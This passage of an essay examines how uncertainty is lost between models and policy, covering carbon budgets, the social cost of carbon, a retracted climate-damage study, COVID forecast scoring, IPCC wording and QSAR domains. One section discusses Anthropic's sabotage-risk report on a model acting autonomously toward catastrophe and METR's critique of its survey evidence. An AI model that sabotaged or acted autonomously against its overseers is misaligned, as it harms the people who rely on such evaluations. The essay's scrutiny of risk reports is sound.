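A usable budget needs several corrections. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) calculates a budget for the 1.5 °C limit in the Paris climate agreement. It subtracts the average human-caused warming of 2016–2025, which was 1.24 °C, and another 0.10 °C for future changes in other pollutants, such as methane, which warms the planet, and aerosols, fine particles that mostly cool it. That leaves 0.16 °C, or about 360 Gt.

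But this amount is counted from the middle of the decade, and people had emitted another 213 Gt by the end of 2025. Subtracting that and a further 7 Gt for thawing permafrost and similar effects leaves about 140 Gt. The published figure is 130 Gt, presumably because the team worked from unrounded numbers. At the 2025 rate, people will emit that much in a little over three years.

Forster gives these budgets from the start of 2026, in Gt of CO2, for different chances of staying below each limit:

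| Limit | 33% chance | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.7 °C | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 |
| 2.0 °C | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

The percentages reflect only uncertainty about the slope. The budget could be about 200 Gt larger or smaller depending on how far countries cut other pollutants, and the central figure assumes that they roughly halve methane emissions between 2020 and 2050. A carbon budget is therefore a projection, although people often quote it as a measurement.

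The 1.5 °C budget has also become more sensitive to small errors because so little of it is left. An error of 0.1 °C in the estimate of warming so far would change any budget by about 220 Gt, which is more than the whole 1.5 °C budget but only about a fifth of the 2 °C budget. In Parker's terms, the model may still be adequate for planning around 2 °C even when it is no longer adequate for estimating how many years remain before warming reaches 1.5 °C.

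The IPCC's Sixth Assessment put the 1.5 °C budget at 500 Gt from the start of 2020, so the new figure is about 370 Gt lower. Emissions since then account for about 250 Gt of the difference. Scientists also revised their estimate of how much warming aerosols have offset, which lowered the budget by roughly another 100 Gt. Most of the rest is because recent years were hotter than expected.

The latest estimate, published on 10 November in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), is slightly higher, at 150 Gt. The extra 20 Gt corresponds to less than a hundredth of a degree of warming, which is too little to count as good news.

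### Models that warmed too fast

While the IPCC was preparing its Sixth Assessment, several of the newest climate models showed surprisingly high *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows if CO2 in the air doubles. In some it was above 5 °C, and in one Canadian model it was 5.6 °C. Much of the increase came from clouds outside the tropics. Some teams had made the mix of ice and liquid water in these clouds more realistic, but this made the simulated climate as a whole less realistic.

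In earlier assessments, the IPCC relied heavily on the spread of the models' results as its range for future warming, which in effect gave every model equal weight. For its Sixth Assessment Report, it estimated climate sensitivity from several kinds of evidence, including the physics of clouds, the warming since 1850 and the climates of the distant past. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. To project global temperature, it gave more weight to models that had reproduced recent warming well, and combined their results with those of an *emulator*, a simpler climate model.

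An emulator is a very small climate model that imitates the large ones. At its simplest it balances two quantities. Greenhouse gases trap F extra watts of heat per square metre, and each degree of warming makes the Earth send λ more watts back into space. The planet stops warming when the two are equal:

T = F ÷ λ

Doubling CO2 adds about 3.9 watts of heating per square metre. If λ is 1.3, the planet eventually warms by 3 °C, and if λ is 0.78, it warms by 5 °C. Another equation accounts for heat sinking into the deep ocean, which slows the warming. The models that warmed too fast behave like emulators with a low λ. The IPCC could therefore keep the emulators' structure, which came from the large models, and choose values of λ that fitted the rest of the evidence. Emulators are also fast enough for researchers to run on more than a thousand emissions scenarios.

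An emulator of this kind doesn't simulate rainfall or coastlines, so a city can't use it to decide how high to build a sea wall. It also doesn't confirm the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity, because the researchers tuned it to that estimate. A plain average of the large models' results still gives the fastest-warming models full weight.

The case for giving these models less weight also has weaknesses. Nobody knows exactly how much warming aerosols have masked, so a model can match past warming for the wrong reasons, or fail to match it and still be right about the future. The IPCC judged a climate sensitivity above 5 °C unlikely but did not rule it out. Officials who want a central estimate should discount these models, but those planning for the worst case have good reason to keep consulting them.

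Older projections of global temperature have been fairly accurate. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 of them, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten matched, and 14 did once the team allowed for modellers' mistakes about future emissions. In 1988, for example, the NASA scientist James Hansen projected too much warming in his middle scenario, mainly because he expected more methane and refrigerant gases than people released.

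Defenders of the Omicron scenarios also argued that the conditions the modellers assumed had not occurred. This defence is stronger for climate models because outsiders can check it. A critic can put recorded emissions into the model and see whether the projection improves.

### From a tonne of carbon to a price

To decide how much to spend on preventing warming, officials need to know more than how much a tonne of CO2 warms the planet. Governments have used *integrated assessment models*, which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy. These models are used to calculate the *social cost of carbon*, the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of CO2.

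The MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, sets out the modelling steps. A modeller projects emissions, the resulting build-up of CO2 in the air, and the warming it causes. A *damage function* then converts the warming into lost economic output. The modeller also estimates the cost of cutting emissions and chooses how to weigh future losses against money today. To find the social cost of carbon, the modeller can run the model twice, adding a little extra CO2 the second time, and compare the damage.

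The social cost of carbon can be estimated very roughly with simple arithmetic. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt of CO₂, one tonne warms the planet by 0.45 trillionths of a degree. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and each degree of warming costs 1% of that, or $1 trillion. The tonne then causes 45 cents of damage a year. If the damage continues forever and the economy never grows, its present value is $22.50 at a discount rate of 2% and $9 at 5%. If each degree costs 3% of output instead, both figures triple.

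The discount rate has such a large effect because most of the damage comes late. At 2%, $100 of damage in 100 years is worth 100 ÷ 1.02¹⁰⁰ = $13.80 today. At 5% it is worth $0.76.

Economists often build the rate from a short formula:

R = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. δ is the discount the modeller applies to people's welfare merely because they live later. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2007 review for the British government, set δ close to zero on ethical grounds and η at 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year, his discount rate is about 2%. William Nordhaus of Yale tried to match the returns investors receive, and set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives 5.5% at the same growth rate. At 5.5%, the $100 is worth 47 cents.

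Stern's recommendations implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a tonne, while Nordhaus arrived at about $11. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, attributes most of the gap to the discount rate. More climate data would not settle this disagreement, because that rate is largely a judgement about what people alive today owe to future generations.

### Pindyck's case against the models

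Pindyck concludes that these models are worse than useless for setting policy. His first argument is that their most important inputs are arbitrary. A modeller who wants strict limits on emissions can choose a low discount rate, one who doesn't can choose a high rate, and each can defend the choice. The model then makes an opinion the modeller already held look scientific. He says the model is hardly needed once someone has picked a discount rate.

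His other argument concerns the damage function. In DICE, Nordhaus's model, the share of output that survives T degrees of warming is

1 ÷ (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

Pindyck objects that neither theory nor data supports this form, or the values of π₁ and π₂. Many modellers respond to such doubts by running the model thousands of times with randomly chosen values and reporting the spread of results, a method called *Monte Carlo simulation*. Pindyck replies that we learn nothing by drawing random numbers for an arbitrary function.

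For example, suppose 2 °C of warming costs 2% of output. If damage depends only on the square of the temperature, 5 °C costs about 11%. If it depends on the cube, 5 °C costs about 24%. Suppose an analyst uses the squared version and varies its one coefficient by up to 50% in either direction. The loss at 5 °C will range from about 6% to 16%, so no run will reach 24%. The analyst has explored the parameter uncertainty, but the larger uncertainty is structural, as it was with the Illinois campus model.

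The squared and cubed versions agree at 2 °C of warming, where there is some evidence, but differ at 5 °C, where there is almost none. Pindyck thinks the damage at high warming matters most, because the main reason for drastic emissions cuts is the chance of a catastrophe.

If a function has some support, random sampling can show which of its numbers matter most and deserve more research. "Nothing" is therefore too strong a verdict on sampling in general, but he is right that sampling can't supply the support.

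### The replies

A reply in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, accepts that the flaws are real but says they were already well known. It points out that the models' assumptions are open to inspection, that some of the damage estimates draw on detailed studies of particular industries, and that the US government published results at several discount rates so that readers could see the difference. These points answer the charge of concealment better than the charge of arbitrariness. An official deciding whether a rule is worth its cost usually ends up looking at the central figure.

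A more practical reply is that US agencies compare the costs and benefits of major rules in dollars, so leaving out climate damage has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Hardly anyone believes that zero is the best guess. In 2007 a federal appeals court used this reasoning against the government, which had set fuel economy standards for light trucks without putting a value on lower CO2 emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied widely, but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

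Pindyck doesn't want a social cost of carbon of zero either. He proposes asking experts how likely various catastrophes are and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. In his example, climate change has a 20% chance of making the economy 10% smaller in 50 years, a 10% chance of making it 30% smaller and a 5% chance of making it 50% smaller, so the expected loss is 7.5% of output. Dividing the present value of avoiding such losses by the required cut in emissions, in tonnes of CO2, gives a social cost of carbon.

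Pindyck's method is far easier to follow than a large computer model, and a minister could argue with each number in it. But the answer still depends on the discount rate, as he admits, and nobody can check how well calibrated experts are when they estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. The method doesn't reduce the guesswork, but making it visible still helps a regulator, because people need to see a guess before they can dispute it.

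### The number in US rulemaking

After the court's decision, the Obama administration set up a working group to agree on one social cost of carbon for all agencies. The group ran three integrated assessment models and in 2010 adopted a central figure of $21 a tonne. The group used a discount rate of 3%, which all its members could accept, though Pindyck notes that they never called it correct. In 2013 the group raised the figure to $33 after the modellers updated their models.

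The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of up to 7%, which brought the value down to between about $1 and $7. The Biden administration counted damage worldwide again and used an interim value of $51. In December 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a central estimate of $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020. The estimate was $120 at a discount rate of 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

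The EPA had improved the method as well as lowering the discount rate. It followed advice from the US National Academies to separate the calculation into parts that different specialists could check. It used an emulator called FaIR for the climate and three separate estimates of damage, which were based on more recent research than the old models. This partly answers Pindyck's complaint about invented functions. It does little to answer his complaint about the discount rate, since lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% still almost tripled the estimated social cost of carbon.

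President Trump disbanded the working group by executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, citing weak evidence for its estimate, among other faults. His administration later told agencies to leave climate damage out of their cost-benefit analyses unless the law required it, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*, a summary of a New York Times report. In June 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal limits on CO2 from power plants. Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* that the agency's analysis put no monetary value on the resulting climate damage.

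The agency did count what the industry would save, so the repeal looked better on paper than it would have with even the 2010 value of $21, and the argument about zero proved accurate. The president wanted no estimate of the damage, whereas Pindyck, whose criticisms sound similar, wanted a cruder one.

On 12 February 2026 the administration revoked the "endangerment finding", the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten human health, which had legally required the government to regulate them. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, expected several court challenges. Chemnick (2026), in *Power plant endangerment repeal enters White House review*, reported that in late August the White House was reviewing a further proposal to permanently end the EPA's regulation of CO2 from power plants, and that the final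 repeal of the existing limits had not yet been issued.

### A retracted damage function

Economists have tried to answer Pindyck by fitting damage functions to data. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published one such attempt in *Nature*. They compared weather with economic growth in more than 1,600 regions over about 40 years, and allowed a year's weather to affect the economy for up to ten years afterwards. They projected that by mid-century average incomes would be 19% lower than without climate change, almost regardless of future emissions.

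The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to test how they would cope with climate change. In November 2024, seven months after the paper appeared, the NGFS added the new damage function to these scenarios. NGFS (2024) reports that projected losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% of world output to 7–15%, mostly because of the lasting effects of bad weather.

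The network had previously chosen pessimistic assumptions to compensate for a damage function that probably underestimated losses. With the new function, it switched to mid-range assumptions. It warned users that the uncertainty was wide and that the scenarios left out tipping points, migration and long-term adaptation, but these warnings did not cover an error in the data.

Two critiques appeared in *Nature* in August 2025. One group found that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. The other critique concerned the margin of error, which was probably too narrow because Kotz and his colleagues had not fully allowed for similarities between neighbouring regions. Such regions tend to have the same weather and the same recessions, so the 1,600 regions in the data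 contain much less independent information than 1,600 unrelated regions would.

The researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, after others had cited it 168 times, according to Retraction Watch. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that they had corrected the data and revised the method, and that *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction. In the new version, which they planned to submit for review, the loss by mid-century is 17% and damage still exceeds the cost of cutting emissions.

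The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that a dispute over the size of the damage doesn't remove the threat. That is true, and the retraction isn't evidence that the damage will be small. But the similar headline figure is only mildly reassuring, because the team changed both the method and the data. Pielke's *Too Big to Fail* quotes a critique that mentions another study, in which researchers tried 800 plausible damage functions and got results ranging from large economic gains to large losses. Evidently, modellers who fit a function to data are still free to choose its form.

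The network left its scenarios in place. In a statement on the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to bear it in mind and said that the scenarios "are not forecasts". This is a poor defence of the affected numbers, because even a projection has to estimate correctly how much damage would follow on a given path, and the retraction undermined those estimates. Other results, such as the costs of moving to clean energy, mostly don't depend on the paper, and NGFS (2025) lists the ones that do.

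Pielke, a persistent critic of the scenarios, complains in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that the network should have fixed the damage function at once, and suggests that the paper could affect nearly everyone's finances. He has a point about the delay, but the wider claim needs more evidence, since several of the best-known official tests used scenarios from before the change. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists such tests by the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan, among others.

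The network could have exposed Uzbekistan's influence before any bank used the numbers by running a routine check: removing one country at a time and recalculating. An AI regulator who writes a newly published capability model into a rule could run a similar check by leaving out one AI system at a time, if the developers release the data.

The NGFS has since set up an independent scientific committee and promised a new method for its next long-term scenarios, which are due at the end of 2026. According to its publications list, it had not released the scenarios by late October.

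## How uncertainty is lost between a model and a decision

Modellers usually know that their results are uncertain, and most say so, but the people who act on those results often end up more confident than the evidence allows. Some of this overconfidence arises because modellers' own uncertainty ranges tend to be too narrow. The rest arises later, as other people combine, summarise and repeat the results.

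### How often the truth falls inside the range

A forecaster who predicts between 20,000 and 50,000 deaths can also state how likely the true number is to fall in that range. *Coverage* is the share of her ranges that turn out to contain the true number. If she gives each range a 75% chance of being right, coverage should be about 75%, and much lower coverage means she was overconfident.

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey in which 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public each made four predictions. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians. For each prediction, participants also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

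One question was how many people in the UK would die of Covid by the end of the year. The official count was 75,346, while the median answer was 30,000 among the experts and 20,000 among the public. Only 36% of the experts' ranges and 10% of the public's contained the true number. On the other three questions, about infections and fatality rates, between 40% and 57% of the experts' ranges contained the true number.

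The researchers recruited their experts through social media, so the sample did not necessarily include the people advising ministers. All the answers also concerned the same epidemic, so one surprise, such as a large winter wave, could make most of the ranges wrong at once. Errors in these ranges are therefore weaker evidence of a general habit than errors about many different events would be.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub has a much longer record. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory set it up in April 2020 to collect forecasts from many teams every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) examined 28 models that predicted weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead. Across the 50 states and 79 weeks, the share of actual death counts that fell within a model's 95% range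 varied from 31% to 93%. It was 59% for the IHME, which by then had replaced its bell curve with a model of transmission.

One of the 28 was a deliberately naive baseline. Its central forecast was always that next month's weekly deaths would equal last week's, and it set its range from past week-to-week changes in deaths. Its coverage was 88%, and only three models did better.

One of those three was the Hub's *ensemble*, a single forecast that combined all the teams' submissions. Its coverage was 90% over the 79 weeks, many of which were quiet. Coverage fell below 80% during some of the surges that Cramer and colleagues looked at separately, including those in North Dakota and Florida.

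Case forecasts were worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that the coverage of 95% ranges dropped below 50% while cases were climbing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The ranges were least reliable during surges, when hospitals most needed them, so even an official who knew the ensemble's average coverage would have trusted it too much then. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

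### Scoring a range

A forecaster can get perfect coverage by always giving enormous ranges. The *interval score*, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance from the range to the outcome, if it falls outside)

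Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance between the outcome and the range adds 10 points. For a 95% range, each unit adds 40 points because the forecaster claimed to be more certain.

As an example, the table shows how SAGE's July 2021 range for peak daily hospital admissions and two invented ranges score against the actual peak of about 1,000. Each range has two scores, one as an 80% range and one as a 95% range.

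| Range | Contains 1,000? | Score as an 80% range | Score as a 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | Yes | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 1,400 to 1,600 | No | 4,200 | 16,200 |
| 600 to 1,800 | Yes | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The narrow forecast beats SAGE's when judged as an 80% range, even though it missed. A hospital manager who relied on it would have prepared for somewhat too many patients, whereas SAGE's range gave her almost nothing to plan with. But the narrow forecast does worst when judged as a 95% range, because a forecaster that confident should not have been off by 400 admissions.

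The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster raises the top of an 80% range by one admission, she adds 1 point for the extra width but avoids 10 points if the outcome is higher still. Raising it is worthwhile only while she believes the chance of a higher outcome is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so her best choice is the range that she thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of exceeding.

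The Hub's results, scored with a version that averages over several ranges, show why coverage alone is a poor guide. One model had 87% coverage, but its ranges and central forecasts were so poor that its score was more than three times as bad as the naive baseline's. The IHME's model had much lower coverage than the baseline but scored about 21% better. The ensemble scored best, 39% better than the baseline.

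A regulator would still have to decide whether the score suits her purpose. It penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, although running out of hospital beds is usually worse than having spare ones. It also compares a prediction with an actual outcome, so nobody can use it on a projection whose conditions never came about.

### What the range leaves out

Modellers usually calculate a range by varying something inside the model, so the range leaves out uncertainty about whatever they hold fixed. For example, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) points out that Report 9's modellers varied only one parameter to get their range of 410,000 to 550,000 around a figure of 510,000 deaths.

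Other researchers later tested CovidSim much more thoroughly. They counted 940 inputs, narrowed them to 19 with some advice from the Imperial team, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In the scenario with stricter controls, the results varied about three times as much, in relative terms, as the inputs did. The average number of deaths across the runs for this scenario was almost double the 8,700 given in Report 9, and a few runs gave five or six times the Report 9 figure.

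Three inputs accounted for at least half of the variation. One was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which doctors could measure. The other two were how far social distancing would reduce contacts and how quickly people with symptoms would isolate. Both depended on what the public and the government did next, so nobody could have known them precisely in March 2020.

Even the wider ranges did not match Britain's recorded deaths well. The comparison was imperfect because the researchers kept R fixed in each scenario and Britain followed neither scenario exactly. But they also did not vary the model's structure, so their ranges left out uncertainty about that structure, the same omission Pindyck criticised in the climate-damage models.

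A crude model's predictions can look more certain than a better model's. Thorén and Gerlee (2024) explain in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* that if two models fit the same data about equally well, the one with fewer adjustable numbers will usually produce a narrower range of predictions, because a few numbers can be estimated more precisely than many. An official comparing two ranges therefore can't assume that the narrower one reflects better knowledge.

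Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 28 models each have a typical error of 100 deaths. If their errors are independent, the average of the models will typically be wrong by about 100 ÷ √28, or 19 deaths. But if the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be wrong by about 72 deaths, and adding a thousand more models of the same kind would reduce that only to 71.

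The Hub's models shared assumptions. Only seven of the 28 explicitly allowed for people to change their behaviour during the forecast period. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. The ensemble had the same error because most of the models in it were wrong in the same direction.

### From scenario to headline

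People who repeat a model's range can leave out its conditions, even when the range is well made. On 18 December 2021, three days after SAGE's modelling group published its Omicron scenarios, the Guardian ran a headline telling readers to expect new restrictions or "up to 2 million daily infections". The headline gave only the top of the range. The figure of 6,000 deaths a day, the top of another range, also became well known. In *Why Governing Pandemics Using Models is Dangerous*, Mike Hulme cites both numbers and argues that gaps between scenarios and reality erode public trust.

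Hulme, who has made similar arguments about climate policy, accepts that most modellers explain their assumptions and distinguish scenarios from predictions, but he still advises "Do not govern risk using models". He is right if he means that a model should not replace political judgement. But ministers who ignored models would still have to guess how bad an epidemic might get, and in April 2020 the public's guesses were even less accurate than the experts'.

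Formal models don't always beat human judgement. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three earlier comparisons, one on influenza-like illness and two on Covid. In all three, people tended to predict cases better than the models did, but in the two Covid studies a combination of models predicted deaths better than a combination of people. An official therefore has reason to ask for both human and model forecasts.

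Like newspapers, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry dropped the conditions on a model's result when it used the word "established" in its executive summary. A summary has to leave something out, and a number is much shorter than the list of assumptions behind it.

### Standard terms for uncertainty

The IPCC has tried to solve this problem by giving its authors a fixed vocabulary. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors use a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, to describe how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. They can therefore report that an outcome is likely but that they have only medium confidence in that judgement.

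Readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms differently than the IPCC intends. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the official definitions, so people took "very likely" to mean less likely than intended and "very unlikely" to mean more likely. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, the answers moved closer to the definitions. Adding the ranges is easy, and a regulator could require it of any report that uses such terms.

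Specialists also have trouble keeping the two scales apart. In a survey by Astrid Kause and colleagues, IPCC authors gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". The IPCC defines each likelihood term by the same range whatever the confidence, though it is natural to read the two together.

The IPCC has also used its vocabulary to account for what models leave out. For its Fifth Assessment, it calculated a range of future warming that should contain 90% of the models' results. Under the highest emissions scenario, this range was 2.6 to 4.8 °C by the end of the century. The IPCC could have called it "very likely" if the models had captured every source of uncertainty, but called it only "likely" because it judged that the models might share errors.

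Nguyen (2024) proposes that epidemic modellers do something similar. He thinks they should use their own judgement to translate a model's raw output into a projection about the real world, rather than present the output itself as one. They should also say how confident they are and explain how far combining several models deals with the uncertainty. Under this approach, SAGE would have had to say whether it believed 6,000 deaths a day was a serious possibility, and why.

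Nguyen argues that letting experts adjust a model's range doesn't make the advice subjective in any harmful way, and choosing a model already involves judgement. A more serious problem is that experts are overconfident too. Recchia's experts gave 75% ranges that contained the death toll barely a third of the time, so an expert who adjusts a model's range by instinct may not widen it enough. But those experts were answering a quick survey, whereas IPCC authors have years to argue with one another.

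For short-term forecasts, a team's past accuracy is a better basis for the adjustment. If its 95% ranges have contained the truth 60% of the time, an official can treat the next one as a 60% range, or trust it even less if cases are rising fast. This requires a record of similar forecasts, which neither SAGE nor anyone else had for Omicron.

### Norms for modellers, and their limits

In a manifesto published in *Nature* in June 2020, Saltelli and colleagues ask everyone who makes or uses models to question a model's assumptions, avoid needless complexity, match the model to its purpose, be wary of how numbers can affect a debate, and admit what they don't know.

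Their most practical demand is that modellers vary everything uncertain at the same time, including the inputs and the mathematical relationships. When three of them did this for estimates of how much land farmers will irrigate in future, the results varied more than fivefold. They think anyone who relies on a model should insist on such an analysis, and a regulator is well placed to do so because she can refuse an application that lacks one.

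Extra detail in a model can add little when a crucial number is very uncertain. To assess a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the US Department of Energy used 286 linked models with thousands of parameters. Yet estimates of how long water would take to seep down to the waste differed by a factor of about a thousand.

The manifesto does not explain what an official should do if an honestly reported range is too wide to plan with. It also gives examples but no evidence that its norms improve decisions. Even a modeller who follows every norm can vary only the relationships she has thought of, as the Illinois campus team found.

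Thorén and Gerlee argue that modelling "domesticates" uncertainty by representing some sources of doubt and leaving out others, which makes a messy situation manageable. Often the reasons for leaving something out have little to do with the decision. The modeller may consider the subject outside her expertise, or worry that including it would make the model unstable. Ministers then discuss the uncertainties that the model can represent, such as the value of R, and may neglect those it can't, such as what happens to hospitals that spend months close to capacity.

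Adding everything to the model doesn't solve the problem either. Thorén and Gerlee describe a Swedish simulation that drew on demography, sociology, medicine and hospital logistics, among other fields, which were too many for any single team to make sound assumptions about. In April 2020 its makers projected that Sweden would have 90,000 deaths by 1 June if it kept its existing restrictions. Sweden made no major changes to them, and about 6,000 people died.

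Thorén and Gerlee doubt that IPCC-style confidence terms would solve the problem. They don't think transparency alone is enough either, because a precise margin of error can mislead readers who don't know what it omits. They recommend that modellers and officials work together from the start, so that the model covers the uncertainties the official is responsible for. This is sensible advice for a health ministry but riskier for an AI regulator, who would be working with the company she is supposed to check. She could still give the company a list of the uncertainties its report must address.

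### Sixteen employees

AI companies' reports can lose uncertainty in the same way. In early 2026 Anthropic reported on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own. That risk depends partly on how capable the model is, and Anthropic wrote that it judged one important ability mainly from an internal survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed believed that, with better tools and supporting software, the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

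The evaluation organisation METR examined the claim as an outside reviewer, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of the 16 had at first answered differently. According to the system card, the longer document describing Anthropic's tests of the model, three of the five had said that such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

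The follow-up may have been reasonable, because "replacement for an entry-level researcher" is vague and some people may have had an easier job in mind than Anthropic did. But METR also thought the follow-up might have pressured the five to change their answers, and it could not tell how much without a fuller description of the process. If Anthropic questioned only those who had said yes, the count could only go down, because any mistaken no would have gone unnoticed.

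The risk report's sentence left all of this out. One more line, such as "Five of 16 first said yes, and none did after follow-up", would have shown a regulator that nearly a third of the people asked had initially disagreed with the conclusion.

Even at face value, 0 out of 16 is weak evidence. If 17% of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them about one time in 20. The employees also work for the same company and use the same tools, so their opinions aren't independent and, like the Hub's models, may all be wrong in the same direction.

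METR called the wording a minor issue and agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low. It objected more strongly to the use of a small survey as the main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities, because it did not think such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. It recommended tests that could set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and noted that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. A developer that published such predictions for each new model, with ranges and stated probabilities, would build a record that a regulator could score.

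## Stating where a model holds

A regulator who has scored a developer's past predictions still has to decide whether the next case is similar enough for the score to apply. A stated domain of validity, meaning the range of cases where the model holds, should settle that, but many are too vague to use. A usable one specifies the question the model is used to answer, the systems it covers and the conditions it depends on. It also includes a test for recognising cases outside the domain and a rule for handling them.

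Modellers tend to leave out the test and the rule. The central banks' network wrote that its climate scenarios "are not forecasts", but this gave banks no way to tell whether a particular use was safe. The IPCC did better when it limited its claim about the link between emissions and warming to roughly the first 2,000 Gt of carbon, because anyone can check whether total emissions have exceeded that amount.

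### Predicting toxicity from structure

For about 20 years, chemical regulators have worked with written domains, which state where a model holds. Companies sell far more chemicals than laboratories could test on animals, so toxicologists fit models, called quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs), that predict a chemical's effects from its structure.

The simplest QSAR is a straight line. Researchers take a few dozen chemicals and measure how readily each one dissolves in fat compared with water, and what concentration kills half the fish in a tank. They fit a line to the results and use it to estimate the lethal concentration of a chemical that nobody has tested on fish.

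In November 2004 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on what should accompany such a model when a regulator considers it. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) asks for:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact effect the model predicts and the kind of experiment that would measure it
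2. an unambiguous algorithm, so that other people can reproduce the predictions
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of how well the model fits its own data, how stable it is and how well it predicts new chemicals
5. a mechanistic interpretation, "if possible"

The fifth principle asks only that modellers consider whether the inputs could plausibly produce the effect, and write down what they concluded. The OECD countries deliberately kept it weak because they did not want to reject useful models that nobody could explain, and they recognised that one model might have several possible explanations. But the domain matters more when a model has no known mechanism, because the only reason to trust a new prediction is that the new chemical resembles those used to build the model.

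An accuracy figure also means little unless the developer states the model's domain. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a later guide for regulators, notes that modellers can generally improve a model's performance by narrowing its domain. A developer who reports 95% accuracy may have excluded the chemicals that are hard to predict.

Companies that sell QSARs don't always publish their algorithms. In 2004 the OECD warned that without the algorithm, nobody could independently establish how well a model performed. The 2023 guidance is less strict. An assessor with access to the software can at least reproduce a prediction, and some agencies may decide that is enough. AI developers who won't publish a model's weights could give auditors similar access.

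### The leverage test

For a fitted line, modellers often mark the edge of the domain using *leverage*, which measures how far a new case lies from the middle of the data. Suppose a modeller fits a line to 20 chemicals whose values of x are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The average is 10.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 665. The leverage of a new chemical is

1/20 + (x − 10.5)² ÷ 665

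A common warning limit is three times the average leverage of the chemicals used to fit the line. That average is the number of fitted quantities (2, the slope and the intercept) divided by the number of chemicals (20), so the limit is 3 × 2/20 = 0.30.

| x | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.05 | Inside |
| 20 | 0.19 | Inside |
| 22 | 0.25 | Inside |
| 25 | 0.37 | Outside |

The upper boundary is at about x = 23.4, so the test allows a little extrapolation beyond the data. If the true relation is a straight line, leverage also measures how uncertain the fitted line is at each point. The standard error of the line's height is the typical scatter of the data multiplied by the square root of the leverage. That is 0.22 times the scatter at the middle of the data and 0.61 times the scatter at x = 25.

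The test's main weakness is that it can't check this condition. Its formula contains no toxicity measurements, so the limits would be the same however well or badly the line fitted the fish data. Leverage accounts for parameter uncertainty but not structural uncertainty.

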